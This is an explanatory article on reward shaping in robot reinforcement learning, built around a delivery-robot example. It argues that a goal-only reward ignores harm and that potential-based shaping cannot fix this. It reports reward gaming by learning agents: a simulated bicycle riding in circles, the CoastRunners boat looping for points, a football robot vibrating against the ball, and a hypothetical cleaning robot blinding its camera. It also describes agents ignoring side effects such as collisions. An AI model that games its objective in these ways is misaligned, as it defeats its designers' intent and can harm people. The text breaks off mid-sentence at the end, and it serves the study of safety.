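# Reward shaping and robot safety: why a reward for reaching the goal may not penalise unsafe actions

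## How a robot learns from a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts get more reward. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk, fly, grasp things and navigate, largely because scoring a result is often much easier than writing the right motor command for every situation.

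The reward function is the rule that scores the robot's behaviour. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide or speed up learning, such as a small bonus for each metre the robot moves towards its goal. The safety problem arises because the algorithm learns only from these rewards. If knocking somebody over doesn't reduce the robot's reward, training doesn't discourage it, and adding rewards for moving towards the goal doesn't change that.

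### A delivery robot with two routes

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a dock to a door. Its engineers give it a reward of +100 for arriving and −1 for each step, to discourage delay. The short route takes 4 steps, and the robot hits a person on 10% of trips. The long route takes 8 steps, and the robot hits a person on 0.5% of trips. After a collision, the robot continues to the door and still receives the +100. It can also stay at the dock, which immediately ends the episode (one complete attempt) with a total reward of 0.

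| Choice at the dock | Steps | Total reward | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 | 100 − 4 = 96 | 10% |
| Long route | 8 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 0.5% |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The short route scores 4 points higher than the long route, but in a thousand deliveries the robot would have a collision on about 100 trips, compared with about 5 on the long route. A learning algorithm that settles on the short route has correctly solved the problem the engineers posed, because their reward function does not include the collision figures in the last column of the table.

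### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) define an MDP by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. For the delivery robot, a state records the positions of the robot and the people near it, and an action is a move.

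The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the earlier history adds no further information. A real robot with a camera rarely satisfies this, because the camera can't see things like a person behind a corner. Roboticists often make the assumption anyway, as a simplification.

A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

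G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the returns are the 96, 92 and 0 in the table. With γ = 0.9, the bonus of 100 for arriving would be worth about 73 at the dock by the short route and about 48 by the long one, so discounting favours speed even without a penalty per step. An optimal policy maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes.

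The method is powerful because the learner maximises return rather than immediate reward, so it can give up reward now to earn more later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is low on battery. Hovering over a dense cluster of users earns a high reward now, but flying off to recharge may earn more in total.

A robot can forecast its return with a value function, which gives the expected return from a state onwards under a given policy. On the short route, the value is 96 at the dock, 97 after one step, then 98, then 99 with one step to go. Each value equals the next reward plus the (discounted) value of the next state, so 96 = −1 + 97. This relation, the Bellman equation, lets an algorithm pass information about the goal backwards, one state at a time, to the place where the robot has to choose. It also shows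 that a collision has no effect on these values, since the value two steps from the door is 98 whether or not the robot has just hit somebody.

### Trial and update

The robot learns without access to the table above. It starts with a policy that is close to random. It then acts, observes the reward and the next state, updates its estimates or its policy, and repeats this cycle many times.

Suppose the robot keeps an estimate for each of its three choices, all starting at 0, and after every trip moves the relevant estimate halfway towards the return it has just received. If it tries the long route first, that estimate rises to 46, then 69, then 80.5, and approaches 92. A robot that always picked the choice with the highest estimate would keep taking the long route and never discover that the short one returns 96. Algorithms therefore include exploration, which means trying actions that do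 not currently look best. In a common scheme, the robot chooses at random a small fraction of the time. Eventually it tries the short route often enough for that estimate to pass 92, and the policy switches to that route. Exploration works as intended in this example by finding the route with the higher return, but that route leads to twenty times as many collisions.

Practical systems keep the same objective but use neural networks for the three estimates, because a robot with cameras and a dozen joints encounters more states than a table could hold.

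### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest sparse reward, used in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), gives the robot 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 for everything else. All failed attempts then have the same return, whether the robot got within a centimetre of the goal or drove the other way, so the algorithm has nothing to guide its search until the first success. A dense reward changes at each step with the robot's progress, such as its distance from the door.

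A reward is sparse when it provides little information, even if few of its values are zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a reward that is the same on every step as sparse, along with one given only at the goal. The delivery robot's −1 is uniform in this way because the robot receives it whether it steps towards the door or away from it.

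That −1 makes the start of training harder. Suppose the engineers stop every trip after 50 steps. A robot that wanders without finding the door gets −50, and a robot that stays at the dock gets 0. Until the robot first reaches the door, all its experience favours staying at the dock.

How long the first success takes depends on how likely the robot is to reach the goal by chance. If the robot picks randomly among four directions at each step, only one is right, and a wrong move ends the attempt, it will complete a 4-step route once in 256 attempts on average, and an 8-step route once in 65,536.

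*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates two possible causes of slow learning: rewards that come late and rewards that few behaviours earn. It uses a model that can be solved by hand, in which an agent commits to a sequence of velocities and earns a high reward only if it ends close to a target. Let d be the distance by which the untrained agent misses, measured in units of the target's effective size (which includes the spread of the agent's own random exploration). For large d, the training time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², so an agent that starts 6 units off needs about nine thousand times as much training as one that starts 4 units off. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Delaying the reward mostly adds a shorter later phase, in which an agent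 that already hits the target straightens its path.

The result probably makes long tasks look easier to learn than they are. The agent in the model fixes all its moves in advance and meets no obstacles, whereas in a building every extra step is another chance of a wrong turn, so a robot also finds longer routes less often. But Vastola and Rajan also found that learning becomes only polynomially slow when the target varies a great deal from episode to episode.

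Experiments with simulated robots show that sparse rewards can prevent learning entirely, but do not always do so. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) compared a new method with established algorithms on six tasks for a small drone and a robot arm. The new method scores attempts by how nearly they satisfy a formal statement of the task. On the Unlock task, it reached a success rate of 87.67%, while the widely used algorithms PPO and SAC never succeeded. The established algorithms performed comparably on only two tasks, which mainly involve reaching a single goal in time and for which a dense reward is easy to design.

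*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) includes a test with a mild case of sparse reward. A simulated arm earned 1 for each of 50 steps on which its fingertip was within 0.01 units of a target. Random movement scored only 0.15 out of 50, yet soft actor-critic (SAC) with ordinary random exploration did about as well as the method under test. A robot that sometimes succeeds by luck has something to learn from. A delivery robot may well reach a nearby door by luck, but probably not one across a hospital.

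Engineers who want denser rewards no longer have to write them by hand. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that takes two camera observations and a goal in words, and estimates how much progress the robot has made between them. On four manipulation tasks with real robots, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. The robots could already do the tasks some of the time, so the results are better evidence that the method improves an existing skill than that it teaches a new one from scratch.

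### What the robot maximises and what people judge

The task reward defines what counts as success. The delivery robot has a goal-only reward, which counts arrival and speed but not harm done on the way. A shaping reward is added to the task reward to make learning easier. Its standard form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. Neither reward has to match the measure people use to judge the finished robot, which might include parcels per hour, complaints and injuries.

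*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and verbal instructions into arm movements. The researchers trained it to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The reward resembles the delivery robot's. The robot receives −1 per step, 0 at the end of a successful episode and a large negative number at the end of a failed one, with no discounting. Human raters judged each episode on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined the judgements into a single label of success or failure. They evaluated the system by different measures, its success rate and the number of successes per hour. With training on the robots' own experience, successes per hour more than doubled on the hardest laundry task and on espresso, and failures fell by about half.

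A robot can learn to avoid what the raters count as failure. In one test, an espresso run counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as dropping the filter holder or spilling the coffee. In another, the researchers tightened the criterion for a folded T-shirt to require that the collar face up, which the robot had often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Bruising a bystander would affect the reward only if somebody counted that as a failure too.

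### Unsafe behaviour and when it happens

Judging safety separately from reward requires a definition of safety that does not depend on reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) starts from a set of failure states that the system should never visit. For the delivery robot, this failure set contains every state in which it is hitting a person, and the robot behaves unsafely when it enters the set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes the goal as a value function that is optimal for the task and also keeps the system out of the failure set. The delivery robot's value function is optimal for its task but leads it into the failure set on one trip in ten.

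A robot that is moving too fast to stop has not yet hit anyone, but no action it can take will prevent the collision. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever. *Viability of Future Actions* requires that avoidance to have probability 1. Both routes carry some chance of a collision, so only staying at the dock meets this standard. Delivering parcels therefore requires accepting some risk, and the choice between the routes depends on how much risk is worth taking to save four steps. The goal-only reward settles that choice by assigning no penalty to a collision.

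A robot that learns among real people can also hurt them while it is still exploring, whatever policy it ends up with. If it tries each route 500 times during training, it will hit someone on about 52 of those trips, nearly all of them on the short route. This is true even if the engineers later deploy it with instructions to take the long one. Training in a simulator avoids those injuries, but if the simulator uses the same reward, the finished policy will still hit people on 10% of trips. On real machines, human supervisors can catch some mistakes as they happen. Amin and colleagues had expert operators watch some of the training episodes and take over the controls when needed, but found that such interventions are disruptive and that even experts do not make them with consistent quality.

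## What reward shaping changes and what it leaves unchanged

Engineers shape rewards so that a robot reaches its first success sooner. A small bonus for each step toward the door would give the delivery robot useful feedback on its first trip, even if it never got there.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews Laud and DeJong's 2003 explanation of the speed-up. They defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. On the long route, the delivery robot makes eight moves before it gets any feedback that the first was good, but with a bonus at every step it gets that feedback immediately. When the horizon is short, training time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than the size of the whole problem.

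The extra rewards are hard to get right, though. Jeon, Heim and colleagues say in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that designing and tuning the reward function is often the main challenge in reinforcement learning. They warn that naive shaping can conflict with the behaviour the engineers want.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because on each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading back.

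Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of states in which every step has a reward of −1 and every step towards the goal earns an extra 3. With the same numbers, the delivery robot would earn 2 for a step forward and lose 1 for a step back, so it would gain 1 point each time it stepped forward and back. Driving straight to the door by the short route would earn it 100 − 4 + 12 = 108. If the engineers stopped each trip after 50 steps, it could earn 131 by pacing for 46 steps, which earns 23, and then delivering the parcel. With no time limit and no discounting, it would do best by never delivering the parcel.

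Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot football. A robot that gets extra reward for reaching the ball "vibrates" against it, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. A smaller bonus might help, but the right size is hard to find, because even a tiny bonus adds up if the robot can collect it indefinitely.

### The policy-invariance theorem

The remedy is to take back whatever the robot gained by moving forward if it then moves back. To do this, engineers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in states they think are closer to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

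F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding this term to a task reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. The result holds for every task reward and for every way in which the environment might respond to the robot's actions.

The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Without discounting, three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ earn a total shaping reward of

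[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum adds the potential of each intermediate state when the robot arrives and subtracts it when the robot leaves, so the two terms cancel. This is called a telescoping sum.

With discounting, the reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much, so that step contributes

γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)

The next step contributes −γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁), which cancels the positive part. After T steps, all that remains is

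return with shaping = return without shaping + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The robot's policy doesn't affect where the robot starts, so the term −Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. If the term for the last state disappears, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. A circling bicycle would also gain nothing, because the shaping rewards over a lap that ends where it began can't add to the return from the task reward.

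Klassen's slides state the same result for individual decisions. The value of an action is the expected return if the robot takes that action and then follows a given policy. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action available in state s, so the differences between actions stay the same. This is true under any policy, including suboptimal ones, so shaping preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between their expected returns.

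### When the theorem applies

For a task that never ends, the last term disappears if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some fixed size. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does its product with the potential. An unbounded potential could grow quickly enough to offset this.

For a task that ends, the standard condition is that every terminal state has a potential of zero. Suppose the engineers give a potential of 150 to the doormat just outside the door, and 0 to every other state. A robot that crosses the mat and delivers its parcel gains 150 and then loses it, for a return of 96. A robot that waits on the mat until the program stops the trip after 50 steps keeps the 150, for a return of 150 − 50 = 100, so the robot would learn to wait outside the door. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*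 points out that the potential must also be zero at the end of an episode that a program cuts short. With that correction, waiting on the mat returns −50. Bahrpeyma notes that engineers who use a neural network to learn the potential have to impose the condition themselves, because learning doesn't guarantee it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other form of shaping may make a worse policy optimal unless the engineers know more about the environment or the task reward. Jenner and colleagues strengthened this result by proving that potential-based shaping is still the only additive form guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal, even if the engineers know that certain moves are impossible, such as driving through a wall. Their proof requires that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to each.

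The converse does not rule out every reward change that isn't potential-based, though it is sometimes misread that way. Adding 10 points for arrival at the door is not potential-based, because a robot that stays at the dock doesn't get them, but the short route still scores highest, by 4 points. Skalse and colleagues (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An engineer who knows the task well enough has more options than the 1999 theorem offers, but has to check them case by case.

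### A low potential near people

Suppose engineers try to make the delivery robot safer through shaping. The short route passes a person, so they set a potential of −50 for the position beside that person and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the robot now earns the following rewards on the short route.

| Step on the short route | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dock | −1 | 0 | −1 |
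| Move beside the person | −1 | −50 | −51 |
| Move away from the person | −1 | +50 | +49 |
| Reach the door | +99 | 0 | +99 |
| Whole trip | 96 | 0 | 96 |

The robot loses 50 points when it comes close to the person and gets them back when it leaves, so the short route still returns 96. The long route avoids that position and still returns 92, 4 points less. A potential of −5,000 would change the middle rows to −5,001 and +4,999, but the short route's total would still be 96.

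Putting the low potential on the collision doesn't help either. After hitting somebody, the robot drives on to the door and regains the points on the way, so a trip with a collision earns as much as a trip without one. If a collision ended the episode, the collision state would be terminal and would need a potential of zero. A robot that hit the person from the position beside them would then get its 50 points back on impact. It would lose the 100 points for arriving, but that loss comes from the task reward, not the shaping.

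These examples follow from the theorem. If the task reward does not depend on harm, neither does the ranking of policies, and potential-based shaping preserves that ranking. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping* similarly notes that if the task reward gives no reason to finish at the goal rather than elsewhere, potential-based shaping can't add one.

With discounting, shaping can reward the robot for staying beside the person or moving closer. If γ = 0.9, the robot loses 45 points when it moves beside the person and gains 50 when it leaves, and the later gain, after discounting, exactly cancels the loss. But while it stands still beside the person, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 on every step. If it moves closer, to a position with a potential of −55, it still receives 0.5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping* shows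 that every continuous negative potential rewards small enough moves in the wrong direction. Over a whole trip, the discounted shaping rewards still cancel, but early in training the robot's estimates of later rewards are poor, and the immediate reward might well draw it towards the person.

A low potential does change the robot's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates already include the potential. For many common ways of choosing actions, the two learners behave identically. The potential of −50 is therefore equivalent to an initial guess that the position beside the person is worth −50. As the robot gathers experience, it corrects that guess towards the true value under the task reward, which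 is 98.

A robot that starts with a low estimate of the short route's value may avoid that route at first, and so hit fewer people early in training. If it stops exploring too soon, it may keep to the long route permanently. But this protection lasts only while the robot's learning is incomplete, which engineers normally treat as a defect to fix.

A better potential may make the robot less safe, because it helps the robot find the short route sooner. In theory, the ideal potential is the value function of the optimal policy. For the delivery robot, that means 96 at the dock, then 97, 98 and 99 along the short route, and 0 at the door. Every step of the short route then earns zero (the first earns −1 + 97 − 96 = 0), while the steps of the long route add up to −4. The robot is therefore penalised for taking the long route long before it reaches the door, but only because that route is four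 steps longer.

Ng and colleagues tested cruder potentials on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. They reported that potentials based on distance and on subgoals substantially reduced learning time, though the theorem doesn't guarantee any such gain. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping* reports that a learner given the ideal potential in a 25-by-25 grid failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when all its initial estimates were 1 or −1, but converged quickly when they were 0.

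Researchers often describe potential-based shaping as safe, which can mislead readers who take that to mean safe for people. Bahrpeyma uses "safety" for results that identify "shaping signals that leave the task solution unchanged", and distinguishes three kinds. They concern whether the optimum survives, whether learning stays stable, and whether the source of the shaping reward stays accurate as the policy changes. None of them involves counting injuries, although Bahrpeyma also advises robotics engineers to analyse physical safety. The potential of −50 is safe in the first sense because it preserves the optimum, but the optimum is a route on which the robot hits somebody on 10% of trips.

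### Shaping that changes the best policy

If the engineers want the 50 points to affect the robot's choice of route, they have to stop giving them back. Suppose the robot loses 50 points whenever it moves beside the person and gets nothing for leaving. The short route now returns 46, the long route still returns 92, and the robot learns to take the long one. This shaping reward is a penalty, and it works because it breaks the condition that Ng and colleagues set out and so changes the problem the robot is solving.

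Breaking that condition can also make a robot less safe. Many researchers give a learner a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it explores more widely. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learner with one such bonus tended to seek out risky situations in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are extremely rare. Researchers named this behaviour "dancing with skulls". A delivery robot with a novelty bonus might similarly collect more reward in a crowd, where people keep moving in new ways, than in an empty corridor.

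Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to design extra rewards that do encourage safety. A barrier function h measures how far a system is inside its safe region. It is positive inside the region, zero on the edge and negative outside. A result from control theory holds that a system that starts inside the region will stay there if

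ḣ + κh ≥ 0

at all times, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. Control engineers also use barrier functions to block unsafe actions directly, but Nilaksh and colleagues simply added ḣ + κh to the reward.

Their simplest test was CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The ordinary reward is 1 for every step. With θ for the pole's angle, ω for the speed at which that angle changes and φ for the largest acceptable angle, one version of the barrier reward adds a multiple of

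φ² − θ² − 2θω

If the pole leans to the right and is falling further right, θω is positive and the reward goes down, but if it leans by the same amount and is swinging back upright, the reward goes up. A plain penalty on the angle would be the same in both cases.

Nilaksh and colleagues don't claim that their reward preserves the optimal policies, and the formula shows that in general it won't. One can rewrite potential-based shaping as

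γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The robot receives a reward when its potential rises and then, with discounting, a small penalty on every step while the potential stays high. The barrier reward also increases when h rises, but because κh has a plus sign, the robot keeps receiving reward on every step while h stays high. If this reward came to 5 points per step in an empty corridor, the delivery robot would gain a net 4 points for each step it waited there, and would delay its delivery for as long as possible. The tasks in the study were mostly balancing and running, which have no endpoint for the robot to delay reaching.

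Across the simulated tasks, policies trained with the barrier reward converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster than those trained with the ordinary reward and used as little as 50–60% of the effort. On CartPole, the quadratic version shown above used 59% as much energy as the ordinary policy. A version that stays nearly flat inside the limits and drops steeply outside them used 79%. This flatter version did best on the simulated walkers. With it, the Humanoid walker converged 1.56 times faster and needed about 49% of the energy to reach the same kinetic energy. A simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, used 78% as much energy as with the ordinary reward.

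None of these figures measures safety violations. For the walkers, Nilaksh and colleagues measured training speed and energy used relative to speed, but not how often a joint went past its limit. They also state that the method gives no safety guarantee and doesn't imply safety during training. The best evidence of a safety benefit comes from the real Go1, which moved unsteadily and fell over with the ordinary reward but followed its commands without falling with the barrier reward, after half as much training. This is encouraging, but Nilaksh and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so we can't easily tell how much of the difference was luck.

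The limits in these robot experiments applied only to joint angles. They help protect the robot's motors and keep its limbs from hitting its body, but a Go1 that keeps its joints within these limits can still walk into somebody. A barrier function could instead be based on the distance to the nearest person, but the study didn't test this.

### Shaping rewards that change during training

The potentials discussed so far are fixed. In many newer systems, the shaping reward changes as the robot learns, because the robot's value estimates improve, people give more feedback, or a language model revises its advice. Bahrpeyma's review, which covers work up to August 2026, calls this dynamic reward shaping.

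Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential can still preserve the optimal policies. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the shaping reward has to be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

so that the potential the robot receives on arriving in a state is the same one it gives up on leaving. Suppose the engineers raise the potential beside the person from −50 to −20 while the robot is standing there. The robot lost 50 points when it arrived, so it must get 50 back when it leaves. If the program applies the new figure and returns only 20, that trip returns 66 instead of 96. The short route then looks worse than the long one, but only because of a bookkeeping error.

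Errors of this kind are easy to make because many learning algorithms store old experiences and reuse them. If a program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored step but keeps the old potential of the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, each step has the right form, but the learner faces a slightly different problem after every update. Bahrpeyma examined a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko that learns its potential from the preferences of a vision-language model and recalculates stored rewards as it learns. The published description didn't make clear which kind of recalculation the method uses, so Bahrpeyma left open the claim that it preserves the optimum.

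One such claim has already turned out to be wrong. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn any extra reward into a changing potential, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can alter the optimal policy. They proposed a simpler alternative, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which steadily reduces the shaping reward's influence to zero before training ends.

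Forbes and colleagues wanted a shaping reward that could stay in place for longer. They proved that some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies even though no potential function can produce them, and used this result to develop a method called Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS). ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the future task reward and the future shaping reward. It adjusts the shaping reward only when that reward would make an action with a lower estimated task reward look best, or make a best action look inferior, and it adjusts it just enough to restore the right choice. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS improved on the novelty bonus alone, which PIES and the earlier potential-based methods had failed to do.

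These methods are useful when the task reward is right and the shaping reward might be wrong. For the delivery robot, the task reward is wrong and the shaping reward would be right. If the engineers added the 50-point penalty for passing the person as a shaping reward, PIES would fade it out before the end of training, and ADOPS would correct it until the short route was optimal again.

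## What happens when the reward counts only reaching the goal

Suppose the people who work in the building judged each trip by

task reward − w × number of collisions

where w is the number of points they would give up to prevent one collision. The delivery robot's goal-only reward is the same formula with w = 0. Its engineers may never have thought about w, but they set it to zero when they left collisions out.

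With a small positive w, the robot would accept a slightly slower route if that prevented enough collisions, but with w = 0 it would not take even one extra step, however many collisions that prevented. The short route would return 96 even if the robot hit somebody on every trip, so the robot would still take it. If the engineers cut the long route to 5 steps, it would return 95, and the robot would still prefer the short one.

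Over 1,000 trips, the short route saves 4,000 steps. If each step takes a second, the robot saves 67 minutes but has about 95 more collisions.

The robot doesn't seek out collisions either. If the quicker route through a building were also the safer one, the same reward would produce a robot that rarely hit anyone, and tests there would not reveal the problem. If both routes were equally quick, neither would earn more reward, and the robot's choice would depend on chance during training.

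### The argument from indifference

The best-known statement of this problem is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer.

Their general argument is that, in a large environment, a reward for one task covers only a few of the things the robot can affect, and so may implicitly treat the rest as unimportant. A robot that maximises such a reward might therefore cause major disruption to gain "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". They add that side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption moves things away from that arrangement.

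The last step of the argument matters mainly for harms that nobody has thought of. We already know that collisions with people are bad, so the delivery example doesn't depend on that step. A reward that doesn't penalise harm leads to it only when the harmful action brings some advantage, or when the robot takes that action by chance and has no reason to stop, and how often this happens has to be measured.

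An engineer who foresees the broken vase can add a penalty for it. But Amodei and colleagues worry that a robot could damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and painted walls, and that listing them all may not be feasible. Researchers have therefore looked for more systematic ways to find missing penalties. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

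### How an omission differs from a loophole

People often group this problem with a more famous one, in which a robot or program earns reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race quickly. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

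DeepMind (2020) classifies the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. On that reading, the boat failed for the same reason as the circling bicycle, and deducting the shaping reward whenever the agent returned to an earlier state would have prevented the failure.

The delivery robot's reward measures arrival correctly, with no such loophole, and the robot arrives on every trip. This makes the robot's fault harder to notice. Anyone who checked how often the boat finished the race would have seen the problem at once, but the same check on the delivery robot would show 1,000 successes in 1,000 trips.

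Amodei and colleagues also distinguish the two problems, which they call "reward hacking" and "negative side effects", and illustrate both with a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera and leave the office dirty. If it is rewarded for cleaning quickly, it might clean the office but knock over a vase on the way.

One system can have both faults. If OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for finishing quickly, the boat would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon. But crashes would still have reduced its reward only by slowing it down, so it might well have rammed other boats whenever that was faster than steering round them.

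### Rewards written by a language model

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what an omission can do to a real robot. In the experiment, the language model GPT-4 wrote reward functions for the four-legged Unitree Go1.

They built on Eureka, their system from the year before. Eureka gives the language model a task description and the simulator's source code, and the model writes several candidate reward functions as code. Eureka then trains a policy on each candidate in simulation and scores each policy on the task. It returns the best candidate, with its score and training statistics, to the language model, which writes a new batch. After several rounds, Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy scored highest.

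The Go1 had to run forward at 2 metres per second, and its score depended only on how closely it matched that speed. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search tends to favour reward functions that don't discourage this. The search can therefore discard safety terms even if the language model writes them.

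DrEureka kept the search and added safety instructions to the language model's prompt. Under these instructions, the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, keeping the torso level and about 0.34 metres high and moving the legs smoothly, away from their joint limits. DrEureka also trained policies with randomised physics, varying friction, mass, motor strength and other properties so that the policies could cope with a real robot that differs from the simulated one. It then tested them on a real 5-metre track.

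| Safety instruction | Randomised physics | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) | Distance on the real robot (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (Eureka) | No | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1.70 | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Yes | Yes, average of 16 settings | – | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Yes | Yes, best of 16 settings | – | 1.83 | 5.00 |

In the main comparison, Eureka covered no distance and the full method covered all 5 metres. The two differ in both the reward and the randomised physics, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The comparison also uses the best of 16 settings, which the researchers could identify only by trying them all on the real robot.

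The comparison without randomised physics changes only the safety instruction, and therefore the reward function the search produced. That change alone increased the robot's distance from 0 to 4.17 metres. Randomised physics then added about 0.45 metres per second to its speed on average. Distances without randomised physics varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 metre, but the difference between 0 and 4 metres is still clear.

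In simulation, the policy trained without the safety instruction ran 0.13 metres per second faster than the one trained with it, dragging three of the robot's feet and its hip along the ground. On the real robot, it fell on its face at the start. Engineers who compared only simulated speeds would have chosen this policy.

The reward functions suggest why. Without the safety instruction, the language model's final reward for each step was

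exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (speed of rotation)

where v is the forward speed. With the instruction, it was a product of five factors:

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × exp(−5 × tilt error) × exp(−0.1 × change in action) × (1 if every joint is within its limits, otherwise 0)

The first formula does not include the height of the torso. Speeding up from 1.70 to 1.83 metres per second adds only about 0.03 to the reward for a step, but if the robot can speed up by dropping its body to the floor, and its movements stay equally smooth, its reward still increases. Under the second formula, the same increase in speed multiplies the reward by 1.14, but lowering the torso by 10 centimetres multiplies it by 0.61, so a robot that did both would lose about 30% of its reward.

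The first formula also penalised jerky actions and rotation, so the experiment shows that a reward can contain some safety terms and still omit the one that matters. Safety terms may not be enough on their own. When Ma and colleagues kept the better reward function but let the language model choose the randomised physics without useful guidance on the ranges, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' protective cut-off.

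The Go1's failure was unusually easy to detect because a robot that falls over also fails its task. The simulator did not reveal that dragging the hip was a bad way to run, but the first test on the real robot did. Task failure would not reveal the delivery robot's collisions, because it still delivers its parcels in the real building.

### Robot models trained on success alone

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, like the one that Amin and colleagues trained to fold laundry and make espresso. Developers usually train these models first to imitate human demonstrations, then sometimes improve them with reinforcement learning, commonly using a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor labels each episode as a success or failure, while *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a rule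 for each task.

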